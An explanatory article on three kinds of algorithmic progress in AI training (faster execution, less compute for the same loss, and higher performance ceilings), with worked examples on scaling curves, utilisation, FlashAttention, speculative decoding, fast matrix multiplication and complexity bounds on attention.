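# Three kinds of algorithmic improvement in AI: faster execution, less compute, and higher ceilings

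## Compute, loss and the three kinds of improvement

An algorithmic improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is a change of method that makes AI systems better or cheaper without better chips or more of them. Some improvements run the same computation faster. Others reach the same result with less computation, and a few reach results that the old method would not reach with any amount of computation. The three kinds can look alike in a single experiment, since each gives a better result for the same money. They differ in what happens when spending increases ten or a thousand times.

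### What a training run consumes and produces

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this step over trillions of tokens.

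Training a model takes data and chip-hours. A chip-hour is one processor in use for one hour. The amount of arithmetic is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual estimate, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of open models, is six FLOP per parameter per token, roughly two for the forecast and four for the correction. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks, and for these the estimate counts only the active parameters. The company Reflection trained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens with 23.4 billion active parameters, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By this estimate, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It used 6,144 chips for a little under four weeks.

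Chips in a training run never reach the peak arithmetic rate that their maker advertises, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for other chips to finish. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a program achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, computes it as the model's observed FLOP per second divided by the chips' combined peak FLOP per second. Beam's run achieved 21 per cent.

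Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) publish the full accounting for a smaller model in *EngGPT2*. Their employer, the Italian firm Engineering Group, used about 235,000 chip-hours for the main phase of training, on NVIDIA A100 chips with a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Average utilisation was again 21 per cent. Multiplying 0.21 by the peak rate and by 235,000 hours, converted to seconds, gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. The six-FLOP estimate, with 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, gives 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is reasonably close given that the rule omits part of the calculation and the inputs are rounded. At the firm's assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, this phase cost about €470,000.

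The first measure of what training produces is the loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text outside its training data, so lower is better. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of one half gives an error of one bit, and a probability of one quarter gives two bits. Some researchers report loss per token and others per byte of text, and they use different logarithm bases, so losses from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

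People want models to answer questions, write programs or solve mathematical problems. These abilities tend to improve as loss falls, though at different rates and times. Researchers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Either a loss or a benchmark score can serve as the measure of performance below, though scores go up as models improve while losses go down.

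### Scaling curves and the irreducible term

A scaling curve shows how performance changes with the compute spent on training. To draw one, a developer trains a series of models of increasing size by one recipe and fits a formula through the results. The best-known formula comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues about a model named Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give it as

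L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A bigger model shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. If the developer always divides the compute between the two in the best proportion, then the FLOP needed for a given loss come to 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5. The exponent makes progress expensive. To come within 0.5 of the constant 1.69 takes about 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and to come within 0.25 takes about 4.4 × 10²³, some ninety times as much. No finite budget brings the loss down to 1.69 itself.

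That constant is the irreducible loss. It exists because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "my sister's name is", even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability among many names. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the term with the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities, and shows that increasing model size and data doesn't change it. In this strict sense, the floor depends only on the text and is the same for every method.

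The evidence for a loss floor is stronger than the evidence for its value. Researchers can only estimate the value by extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates for web text from 1.68 to 2.01. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, but the best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, had reached 0.638, so the curve between those values is conjecture. The estimated floor can also nearly vanish under a different formula. For models of computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) finds a large floor with the Chinchilla formula and almost none with the Farseer law. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) therefore calls its shared floor an assumption about the shape of the curve, which measurements at finite scale cannot establish.

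The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model can read. On average, more context never makes the next token harder to predict, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) bases its theory on the hypothesis that the remaining uncertainty falls as a power law with context length. A method restricted to short passages therefore has a higher floor than one that reads long passages, even when both train on the same text. So a method's floor can be well above the floor set by the text itself, and a better method can have a lower one.

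### From chip-hours to performance in two steps

The path from what a developer pays to what the developer gets has two steps:

C = u × p × H

P = f(C)

In the first line, u is utilisation, p is the peak rate of one chip, H is the number of chip-hours, and C is compute in FLOP. In the second, f is the method's scaling curve and P is performance, here a score that rises as models improve. Buying more chips raises H, and buying better ones raises p. The three kinds of algorithmic improvement act on u and f.

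A **throughput gain** raises u. The program computes the same function, up to rounding, in less time on the same hardware. Gundlach and colleagues describe FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out one of a language model's central operations, as saving time without changing the FLOP count. EngGPT2's utilisation peaked at 31 per cent. If it had stayed at that level, the same 5.5 × 10²² FLOP would have taken about 159,000 chip-hours instead of 235,000. Engineering Group would have had a model of the same quality sooner and for about €150,000 less.

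A **compute-efficiency gain** lets a new method reach a given loss or score with fewer FLOP, which shifts f toward less compute. In the simplest case, the new curve is f(gC), where g is a constant. If g = 2, the new method matches every old result with half the compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a better method of encoding word order as an example and draws such a gain as a leftward shift of the curve.

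A method's ceiling is the limit of f, the best result the method approaches as its compute grows without limit and the other stated inputs stay fixed. A **ceiling gain** raises this limit, making results above the old ceiling reachable. When the measure is a loss, the ceiling is a floor, and the gain lowers it.

Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by g, the efficiency gain over some reference method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses this quantity, with matching notions of effective data and effective parameters, to estimate how fast methods have improved. Effective compute equals g × u × p × H, so doubling utilisation, u, has the same effect on performance per chip-hour as doubling g.

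Throughput gains and compute-efficiency gains still differ in two practical ways. Utilisation cannot exceed 1, so a program that runs at 21 per cent can improve by less than a factor of five, whereas nobody knows a comparable bound for g. Also, only compute-efficiency gains change how capable a model can be for a given number of FLOP. This matters for rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A throughput gain doesn't change a model's FLOP count, but a compute-efficiency gain lets a developer build a more capable model below the threshold.

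Researchers compare methods with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method. The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, who compute it as follows. Train a model with compute C by the new method and note its score. Then find the compute C′ at which the old method, trained as economically as possible, would get that score. The gain is C′/C. Beam's developers apply the same idea to loss. They fit a curve L = aC^b + c to their baseline, with b negative, and credit a change that reaches loss L with compute C with an efficiency of

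(1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

The formula holds only if L is greater than c, the loss that the baseline approaches as its compute goes to infinity. No finite amount of compute would bring the baseline to a loss of c or lower.

### What has to stay fixed

"At any amount of computation" has no meaning until one says what else may change along with the computation.

A method's limit depends on whether it can keep using fresh text or has to repeat a fixed dataset. Beam's training mixture held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, which the run used 1.73 times over on average. Small test runs on the full dataset would repeat almost nothing, so they would overstate the benefit of a change that only works on fresh text. Reflection therefore shrank the dataset in proportion to the length of each test run, so that every source repeated about as often as in the final run.

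Davidson and colleagues point out that the relation between compute and capability also depends on the model family, so a compute-equivalent gain is always relative to a family. A ceiling can be narrower still and apply to a single model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) specify a "fixed model and training data" for their scaling curve. They study reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. With the model and data fixed, extra compute can only add more rounds of practice, and the curve flattens at the limit of what that model can learn from those tasks. A larger model has a different limit, so a ceiling for one model of 8 billion parameters does not apply to its whole family.

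Inference compute, which is used to run the finished model, is easy to overlook because C does not include it. One technique that Davidson and colleagues review generates 100 candidate solutions to a mathematical problem and has a second model pick the most promising. It improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. Some of that gain comes from a better method and some from using more compute per question, so Davidson and colleagues list inference compute separately. For the same reason, a claim that a new method raises the ceiling has to compare it with the old method at the same compute per question.

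### A worked example with three curves

Suppose that a method scores

P = 0.50 / (1 + 1000/H)

on some benchmark after H chip-hours of training, with data, model family and inference budget all fixed. The numbers are invented, but the shape is the simplest case of the curve that Khatri and colleagues fit to real training runs. The 0.50 is the ceiling, and the 1,000 is the point at which the method has covered half the distance to it. At 1,000 chip-hours the score is 0.25.

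If throughput doubles, each chip-hour does the arithmetic that two did before, so H chip-hours give the score that 2H used to give, and the curve becomes 0.50 / (1 + 500/H). A method that needs half the compute for every score, with throughput unchanged, gives the same formula. In both cases the score at 1,000 chip-hours rises to 0.333, but the score never passes 0.50 however many chip-hours are used.

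Another method has the curve 0.60 / (1 + 1000/H). Like the old method, it reaches half its ceiling at 1,000 chip-hours, but its ceiling is higher.

| Chip-hours | Old method | Double throughput, or half the compute | Higher ceiling | Compute-equivalent gain of the higher-ceiling method over the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.055 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 1.5 |
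| 2,000 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.480 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.455 | 0.500 | infinite |
| 100,000 | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.594 | infinite |

The last column is the number of chip-hours the old method needs to match the higher-ceiling method's score, divided by the number the higher-ceiling method uses. At 1,000 chip-hours the higher-ceiling method scores 0.30, for which the old method needs 1,500, a gain of 1.5. At 4,000 it scores 0.48, for which the old method needs 24,000, a gain of 6. At H chip-hours the gain is 6000/(5000 − H), which grows without bound as H approaches 5,000. At 5,000 the new method scores 0.50, which the old method approaches but never reaches, so from that point on the gain is infinite, though Gundlach and colleagues prefer to call it undefined.

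The method that halves the compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 in every row. Doubling the throughput also halves the chip-hours, but its gain measured in FLOP is exactly 1, because the program still does the same arithmetic.

The measured gain also depends on which method's compute is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old method's budget and calculate how much less compute the new method needs for the same score. At 1,000 chip-hours, this gives a gain of 1.4 for the higher-ceiling method, compared with 1.5 under Davidson and colleagues' procedure. The difference is small at this budget but large at higher ones. Gundlach and colleagues' measure is finite at every budget because the new method can reach every score the old one can. It rises steadily with the budget, but it doesn't show when the new method starts reaching scores that the old one cannot.

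A developer who tried these methods at 1,000 chip-hours would choose the one that halves the compute, because it scores 0.333 against 0.300. At 100 chip-hours the choice would look even clearer. Above 2,000 chip-hours it is the wrong choice, and at 100,000 it scores almost 0.1 lower than the alternative on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a practical danger because developers normally use small tests to choose between methods, since large ones cost too much to repeat. Khatri and colleagues found training methods that led at small compute and fell behind at large compute. Beam's developers had a related problem when they decided how selective to be with web pages. Their smallest test favoured keeping only the best three of twenty quality tiers, and their largest favoured six. For the full run, which was much bigger than either test, they kept nine.

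The remedy is to test at several sizes and look at the trend. In the example, the gain from the higher-ceiling method rises from 1.2 at 100 chip-hours to 1.5 at 1,000, while the gain from halving the compute stays at 2. An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Reflection requires such a series of tests for every change to its training recipe, though it found little signal in models below half a billion active parameters and treats differences under 5 per cent as noise.

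A gain that grows with scale does not prove that the ceiling has moved, because a method with a steeper curve and the same limit also gains more at larger scale. Over a short range, the two can be impossible to tell apart. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than the old one in every test a developer has the resources to run, but better at larger scales.

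### Recursive loops

The distinction between the three kinds matters most when AI systems make the improvements. A recursive loop is a process in which AI systems improve the means of making or running AI systems, and the improved systems then do so again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks when such a loop produces self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress whose growth rate keeps rising without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. Throughput gains alone cannot sustain it for long because, as the paper notes, a kernel (the code for a single operation on a chip) that runs at 50 per cent efficiency can only double its speed. Compute-efficiency gains may multiply for much longer, but capabilities can still stall if the models face a hard ceiling. In the example above, a loop that halved the required compute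 ten times over would make 1,000 chip-hours equivalent to 1,024,000 of the original ones, and the score would be 0.4995. If the next round of improvements required a system that scores 0.55, the loop would stop there until a person or an AI system found a ceiling gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a stall of roughly this sort as one possible future, in which further progress might need a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet begun to level off.

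## Faster execution of the same computation

A program can compute the same function faster by carrying out the same operations with less waiting, up to the chip's peak rate. It can also use fewer operations, down to the function's complexity, which is the smallest number of operations any method can use to compute it.

Both are throughput gains, but the usual accounting doesn't separate them. Developers compute utilisation from the six-FLOP rule, which assumes schoolbook matrix multiplication whatever the chip actually does. A program that used an arithmetic shortcut would do fewer operations than the rule counts, so its reported utilisation could in principle exceed 100 per cent. The factor-of-five limit on a run at 21 per cent therefore holds only as long as nobody finds a usable shortcut.

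### Arithmetic and memory traffic

A chip keeps most of its data in a large main memory, while its arithmetic units use data from a smaller, faster memory beside them. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a peak rate of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Its main memory delivers about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. In the time one byte takes to arrive, the chip could do about 280 operations.

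The roofline model turns this comparison into a speed limit:

attainable rate = min(peak rate, bandwidth × intensity)

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory delivers per second, and intensity is the number of FLOP a program does per byte it moves. On a graph of rate against intensity, the limit on the rate rises in a straight line until it reaches the peak, then stays flat. On a B200, the flat part begins at about 280 FLOP per byte.

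Multiplying two n × n matrices the schoolbook way takes about 2n³ FLOP. With two bytes per number, reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6n² bytes, so the intensity can reach n/3 FLOP per byte. At n = 16,384 that is about 5,500, far into the flat part, where only arithmetic speed limits performance. Adding two matrices takes one operation for every six bytes, so a B200 doing nothing else would run at 0.06 per cent of its peak. Faster arithmetic units would not speed up the addition, but merging it with the step before or after it would, because the intermediate result would no longer travel to main memory and back.

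### FlashAttention

Attention is the operation that passes information between the tokens in a text. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The score of one token for another is the inner product of the first token's query and the second token's key, times a constant. Softmax then turns each token's scores into weights that sum to one, by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their sum. The token's output is the weighted average of the values.

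A text of N tokens has N² scores, and a straightforward program writes them to main memory, reads them back to compute the weights, then writes the weights and reads them back. For 8,192 tokens and lists of 128 numbers, the matrix products take 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or 15 microseconds at the B200's peak rate. The four passes over a table of 67 million numbers move 537 megabytes, which takes 67 microseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle for most of that time.

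FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never stores the table. It loads a block of queries, called a tile, into the fast store and goes through the keys and values one tile at a time. Softmax makes this awkward because its denominator depends on every score in the row. Programs also subtract the row's largest score before taking exponentials, to keep the numbers in range, and the largest score may be in the last tile. The program therefore keeps three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials so far (ℓ) and the weighted sum of values so far (O). With each new tile it computes

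m′ = max(m, largest score in the tile)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(Sⱼ − m′)

O′ = e^(m − m′) O + Σ e^(Sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

where Sⱼ and vⱼ are the scores and values in the tile. After the last tile, O/ℓ is the output.

For example, suppose a query has scores 1 and 3 in one tile and 4 and 2 in the next, and the corresponding values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. After the first tile, the running maximum m is 3, the sum of exponentials ℓ is 1.135, and the weighted sum of values O is 21.35. The second tile raises the maximum to 4, so the program multiplies both sums by e⁻¹ before adding the new terms, which gives ℓ = 1.553 and O = 43.27. The output is O/ℓ = 27.86, exactly the result of using softmax over all four scores at once.

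Later versions further reduced the time that parts of the chip spend waiting. FlashAttention-2 divided the work better and FlashAttention-3 ran softmax at the same time as the matrix products, as Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) recount in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*. FlashAttention-4, from 2026, is for Blackwell chips, whose matrix units have sped up more than the parts around them. For a tile of 256 queries and 128 keys, its designers estimate 2,048 clock cycles for the matrix products, another 2,048 for exponentials and 1,536 for traffic within the fast store. These would take 5,632 cycles one after another, but 2,048 in perfect parallel. *AVO* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that writes such kernels, describes how FlashAttention-4 gives separate groups of threads the jobs of loading data, computing softmax and rescaling the sums,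 and runs them concurrently on two tiles of queries. FlashAttention-4 also computes 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials with ordinary arithmetic, to reduce the load on the dedicated unit.

Stashuk and colleagues then removed the rescaling in dense attention, where every token attends to every other. Subtracting any constant from a row of scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so they subtract a constant fixed in advance instead of a running maximum. This works as long as the exponentials stay within the range of the number format. Over 24 test cases, their kernel was on average 7.3 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4. The gains were smaller in causal attention, the kind most language models use, where tokens attend only to earlier ones. There the forward pass was 1.5 per cent slower, but the backward pass, which computes the corrections during training, was 8 per cent faster.

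In a profile of the dense forward kernel, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles. Removing every idle cycle would make the kernel only 3.7 per cent faster, so any larger speedup on this chip would require doing less arithmetic.

### Speculative decoding

A trained model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the active parameters from main memory, and it uses each of them for one multiplication and one addition. That is two FLOP per two-byte parameter, an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte, so a B200 serving a single user would run at less than half a per cent of its peak. Companies serve many users at once so that the chip can use a parameter for several answers each time it reads it. Speculative decoding lets the chip use it for several tokens of the same answer.

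A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens. The large model then computes its own probabilities at every position in one pass. This takes about as long as processing one token, because most of the time goes to reading the parameters. If the draft model gave token x probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the program accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

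This does not change the distribution of the output. The probability that the draft model proposes x and the program accepts it is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The total probability of a rejection is R = 1 − Σ min(p, q). Since p sums to 1, the quantities max(0, p − q) also sum to R. The probability of a rejection followed by the replacement x is therefore R × max(0, p(x) − q(x))/R = max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The total probability of outputting x is min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which equals p(x) whichever of p(x) and q(x) is larger.

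Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The program accepts three quarters of the proposed "yes" answers, which gives "yes" a final probability of 0.6. It accepts every proposed "no", which contributes 0.2, and replaces each rejected "yes" with "no", which adds the other 0.2. A bad draft model slows the program, but the final probabilities still match the large model's. Individual answers may still differ from those the large model would have produced alone, since both are random draws.

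If the program accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently, then a draft of k tokens yields an average of (1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a) tokens per pass of the large model, including the one that the large model adds at the end. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is 3.4 tokens. If each draft step takes 5 per cent as long as a pass of the large model, generation is 2.8 times as fast. Each token requires more arithmetic, because the large model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens. The method is worthwhile only while the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, so a server that already handles hundreds of users together gains less.

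### Headroom in large training runs

Training on thousands of chips adds another kind of waiting. In the simplest arrangement, each chip calculates corrections to the parameters from its own share of the text, and all the chips must average their corrections before the next step. A simple program calculates the corrections for every layer before starting this exchange. But the calculation runs from the model's last layer to its first, so a faster program can send the last layer's corrections over the network while the chip works on the preceding layer. If computation takes 70 milliseconds and communication takes 30, this can shorten the step from 100 milliseconds to 70. Overlapping the two can at most double the speed, because the step still takes at least as long as the longer one, which is at least half their sum.

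Mixtures of experts make this harder. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that a larger ordinary model needs more chips but also does more computation per token, so communication takes a smaller share of each step. A mixture of experts needs more chips to hold all its sub-networks, but its computation per token doesn't grow proportionally, so there is too little computation to hide the communication behind.

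Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, for example, had 21 per cent utilisation during steady running. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an average of 18 per cent when the time the program needs to get back up to speed after each restart is included. The reciprocal of utilisation is the largest speed-up that less waiting could bring.

| Program | Share of peak | Largest further speed-up |
|---|---|---|
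| Beam, including warm-up after restarts | 18% | 5.6 |
| Beam, steady running | 21% | 4.8 |
| EngGPT2, average | 21% | 4.8 |
| EngGPT2, best | 31% | 3.2 |
| A program at half the peak | 50% | 2 |
| Dense forward attention kernel of Stashuk and colleagues | 96% | 1.04 |

The figures for whole runs overstate the idle time somewhat. Beam's count leaves out recomputation, in which the chips recalculate intermediate results that would take too much memory to store. The peak is also ambiguous when a run mixes number formats, since chips process less precise numbers faster. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) uses a harmonic mean of the peaks, weighted by the FLOP done in each format. If half the FLOP run on units with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per second and half on units twice as fast, the effective peak is 3 × 10¹⁵ per second.

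A model design that runs at higher utilisation can also learn less per FLOP. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) trained four mixture-of-experts models on 64 chips. One had a lower loss than another at the same number of FLOP, but the second ran at higher utilisation and got about 1.2 times as much computation from the same hardware. Late in training, the second had the lower loss for the same hardware time. A developer who compared the two only by FLOP would therefore pick the wrong one, and in other cases comparing designs only by utilisation would also lead to the wrong choice.

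An attention kernel at 96 per cent can sit inside a run at 21 per cent because attention is a small part of the run. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the consequence. Suppose a program takes time T and spends a fraction p of it in one part. If an engineer makes that part s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the new time is (1 − p)T + pT/s. The whole program's speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

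speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − p). If attention takes 20 per cent of a training step, doubling its speed makes the step 1.11 times as fast, and making attention instantaneous would make the step 1.25 times as fast. The 7.3 per cent improvement over FlashAttention-4 would make the step 1.4 per cent faster.

In Beam's training, the core attention computation accounted for about 2 per cent of the FLOP. If its share of the time was similar, making it instantaneous would have sped up the run by only about 2 per cent. Removing the warm-up after restarts would have raised average utilisation from 18 to 21 per cent, a gain of about 17 per cent, without changing any kernel.

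### Fast matrix multiplication

The simplest way to use fewer operations is to skip those whose result is already known. In causal attention, scores for later tokens always get a weight of zero, so Stashuk and colleagues skip some blocks of these scores. At 4,096 tokens this removes 3 per cent of the matrix products, and a smaller share for longer texts. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's arithmetic, has no such obviously useless steps, so reducing its operations requires algebra.

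The standard method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that eight is the minimum and found a way to do it with seven. His method extends to large matrices because the entries can themselves be matrices. A program cuts each n × n matrix into four blocks, multiplies the blocks with seven products instead of eight, and computes each of those products the same way. Each time the block size halves, the number of products grows sevenfold, so the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81, instead of n³. The method needs extra additions, but they don't affect the exponent.

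For decades mathematicians looked for the smallest possible exponent for matrix multiplication. By 2024 they had lowered it to about 2.371. The only known lower bound was 2, which follows from the size of the input and output, and many researchers conjectured that the exponent was 2, according to Alman and Li (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4. On 24 November it released another that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

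OpenAI's original upper bound didn't come with an explicit algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) builds one using polynomials. To find the products of one polynomial A with c + 1 others, P₁ to P_(c+1), a program multiplies A by the c differences Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, where z is the polynomials' variable. It then multiplies the results by suitable powers of z and adds them, which cancels everything except AP₁ − z^c AP_(c+1). For large enough c, these two terms do not overlap, so the program can read off AP₁ and then recover the other products one by one from the differences. The gap between the two terms also has room for part of one further product, so the program gets c + 2 results from c multiplications.

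Pass applies this packing in many variables at once to obtain a recipe like Strassen's for multiplying matrices in blocks. For a given c, the recipe can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

At c = 2 this is 3, which is no improvement. At c = 10 it is 2.367, which is better than the record before OpenAI's work. At c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

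OpenAI's proof of the lower bound is by contradiction. A faster algorithm would make it possible to compress a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different, to a size that another theorem rules out. The result also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

For n = 16,384, a realistic size for a large model, the ratio of n³ to n^2.25 is about 1,450. The schoolbook method uses 4.4 × 10¹² multiplications, and the lower bound for any method is 1.5 × 10⁹, so no algorithm can reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of about 2,900. This limits the gain from shortcuts, just as the chip's peak rate limits the gain from reducing waiting.

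This saving is not available in practice. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because the constant factor in front of n^2.25 is enormous, and Maier expects no change to practical computing. If the constant were a million times that of the schoolbook method, the new algorithm would be faster only for n above 10⁸. A single matrix of that size, at two bytes per entry, would take up 20 petabytes.

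Strassen's method has a small constant, but it is still hard to gain speed from it on current chips. At n = 16,384, the schoolbook method takes 3.9 milliseconds at the B200's peak rate, and one level of Strassen's recursion saves an eighth of that, about 0.5 milliseconds. But it also needs 18 additions and subtractions of 8,192 × 8,192 blocks. If each one goes through main memory, together they move 7.2 gigabytes, which takes 0.9 milliseconds and makes the program slower overall. The method would save time above about n = 30,000, or at smaller sizes if the programmer merges the additions into the products. It also has larger rounding errors, which is a drawback with 16-bit numbers.

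### Lower bounds on attention

Fast matrix multiplication doesn't remove the N² scores in attention, which come to take up most of the computation as texts get longer. In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues argued that no algorithm can compute softmax attention in substantially less than quadratic time. Josh Alman and Zhao Song reached a similar result in 2023 for inputs with large enough entries. Both results depend on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about Boolean satisfiability.

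Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula in n yes-or-no variables, made of clauses that must all hold, can be made true by some assignment of values. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) was the conjecture that no algorithm does substantially better when clauses may be long. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^((1−ε)n).

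The orthogonal vectors problem connects SETH to attention. The problem is to decide whether two lists, each of N vectors of zeros and ones, contain a pair, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same place. A reduction from satisfiability splits a formula's n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible assignments, and turns each assignment into a vector with a 1 for every clause it fails to satisfy. If a vector from one half shares no 1 with a vector from the other, their assignments together satisfy every clause. With N = 2^(n/2), an algorithm that found such pairs in time N^(2−ε) would solve satisfiability in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, contradicting SETH. A fast enough attention algorithm could find orthogonal vectors this quickly, so under SETH it could not exist either.

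In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately announced algorithms that refute SETH, the premise of the argument above. The conclusion may still be true, because refuting a hypothesis doesn't make its implications false, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The reduction turns a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors into one for satisfiability, but nobody knows how to do the reverse. According to Chukhin's *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), the conjecture that orthogonal vectors need essentially quadratic time is still open, and the best known algorithm improves only slightly on exhaustive search. Chukhin also proves the conjecture without any assumption for circuits of fixed depth, a restricted type of computation, when the vectors are long enough.

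The lower bound for attention can rest directly on that conjecture, as Huang and Chen (2026) show in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* for queries and keys whose length grows with the text, however slowly. The refutation of SETH removes one reason to believe the bound, but it doesn't provide a faster way to compute attention. The new satisfiability algorithm isn't practical even for satisfiability. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version with the best bound is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

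Subquadratic algorithms for exact softmax attention exist when queries and keys are very short. Keys whose scores are far below the maximum get almost no weight, so Huang and Chen's algorithm skips them and uses geometry to find and sum up the rest. When each query and key has d numbers, the time for N tokens grows roughly as N^(2 − 2/(k+1)), where k is d/2 rounded down. That is nearly linear for d = 2 or 3 and N^1.33 for d = 4 or 5. The kernels described above work with d = 128, where the exponent is 1.97. At a million tokens, this would reduce the time by a factor of at most 1.5, before counting the extra factors that depend on d, which the formula omits.

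## Less compute for the same loss

Compute-efficiency gains come from changes to the network's design, the rule for adjusting its parameters, or the training text. Researchers usually measure such a gain by ablation. They replace one component of a complete training method with its older equivalent, train again, and compare how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss.

### Removing one component at a time

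Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. By the six-FLOP estimate, each run took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly one two-billionth of Beam's compute. For each version, they tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest they all reached.

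| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

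Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. A position encoding gives the network the order of the tokens, and an activation function is the simple non-linear step between matrix multiplications.

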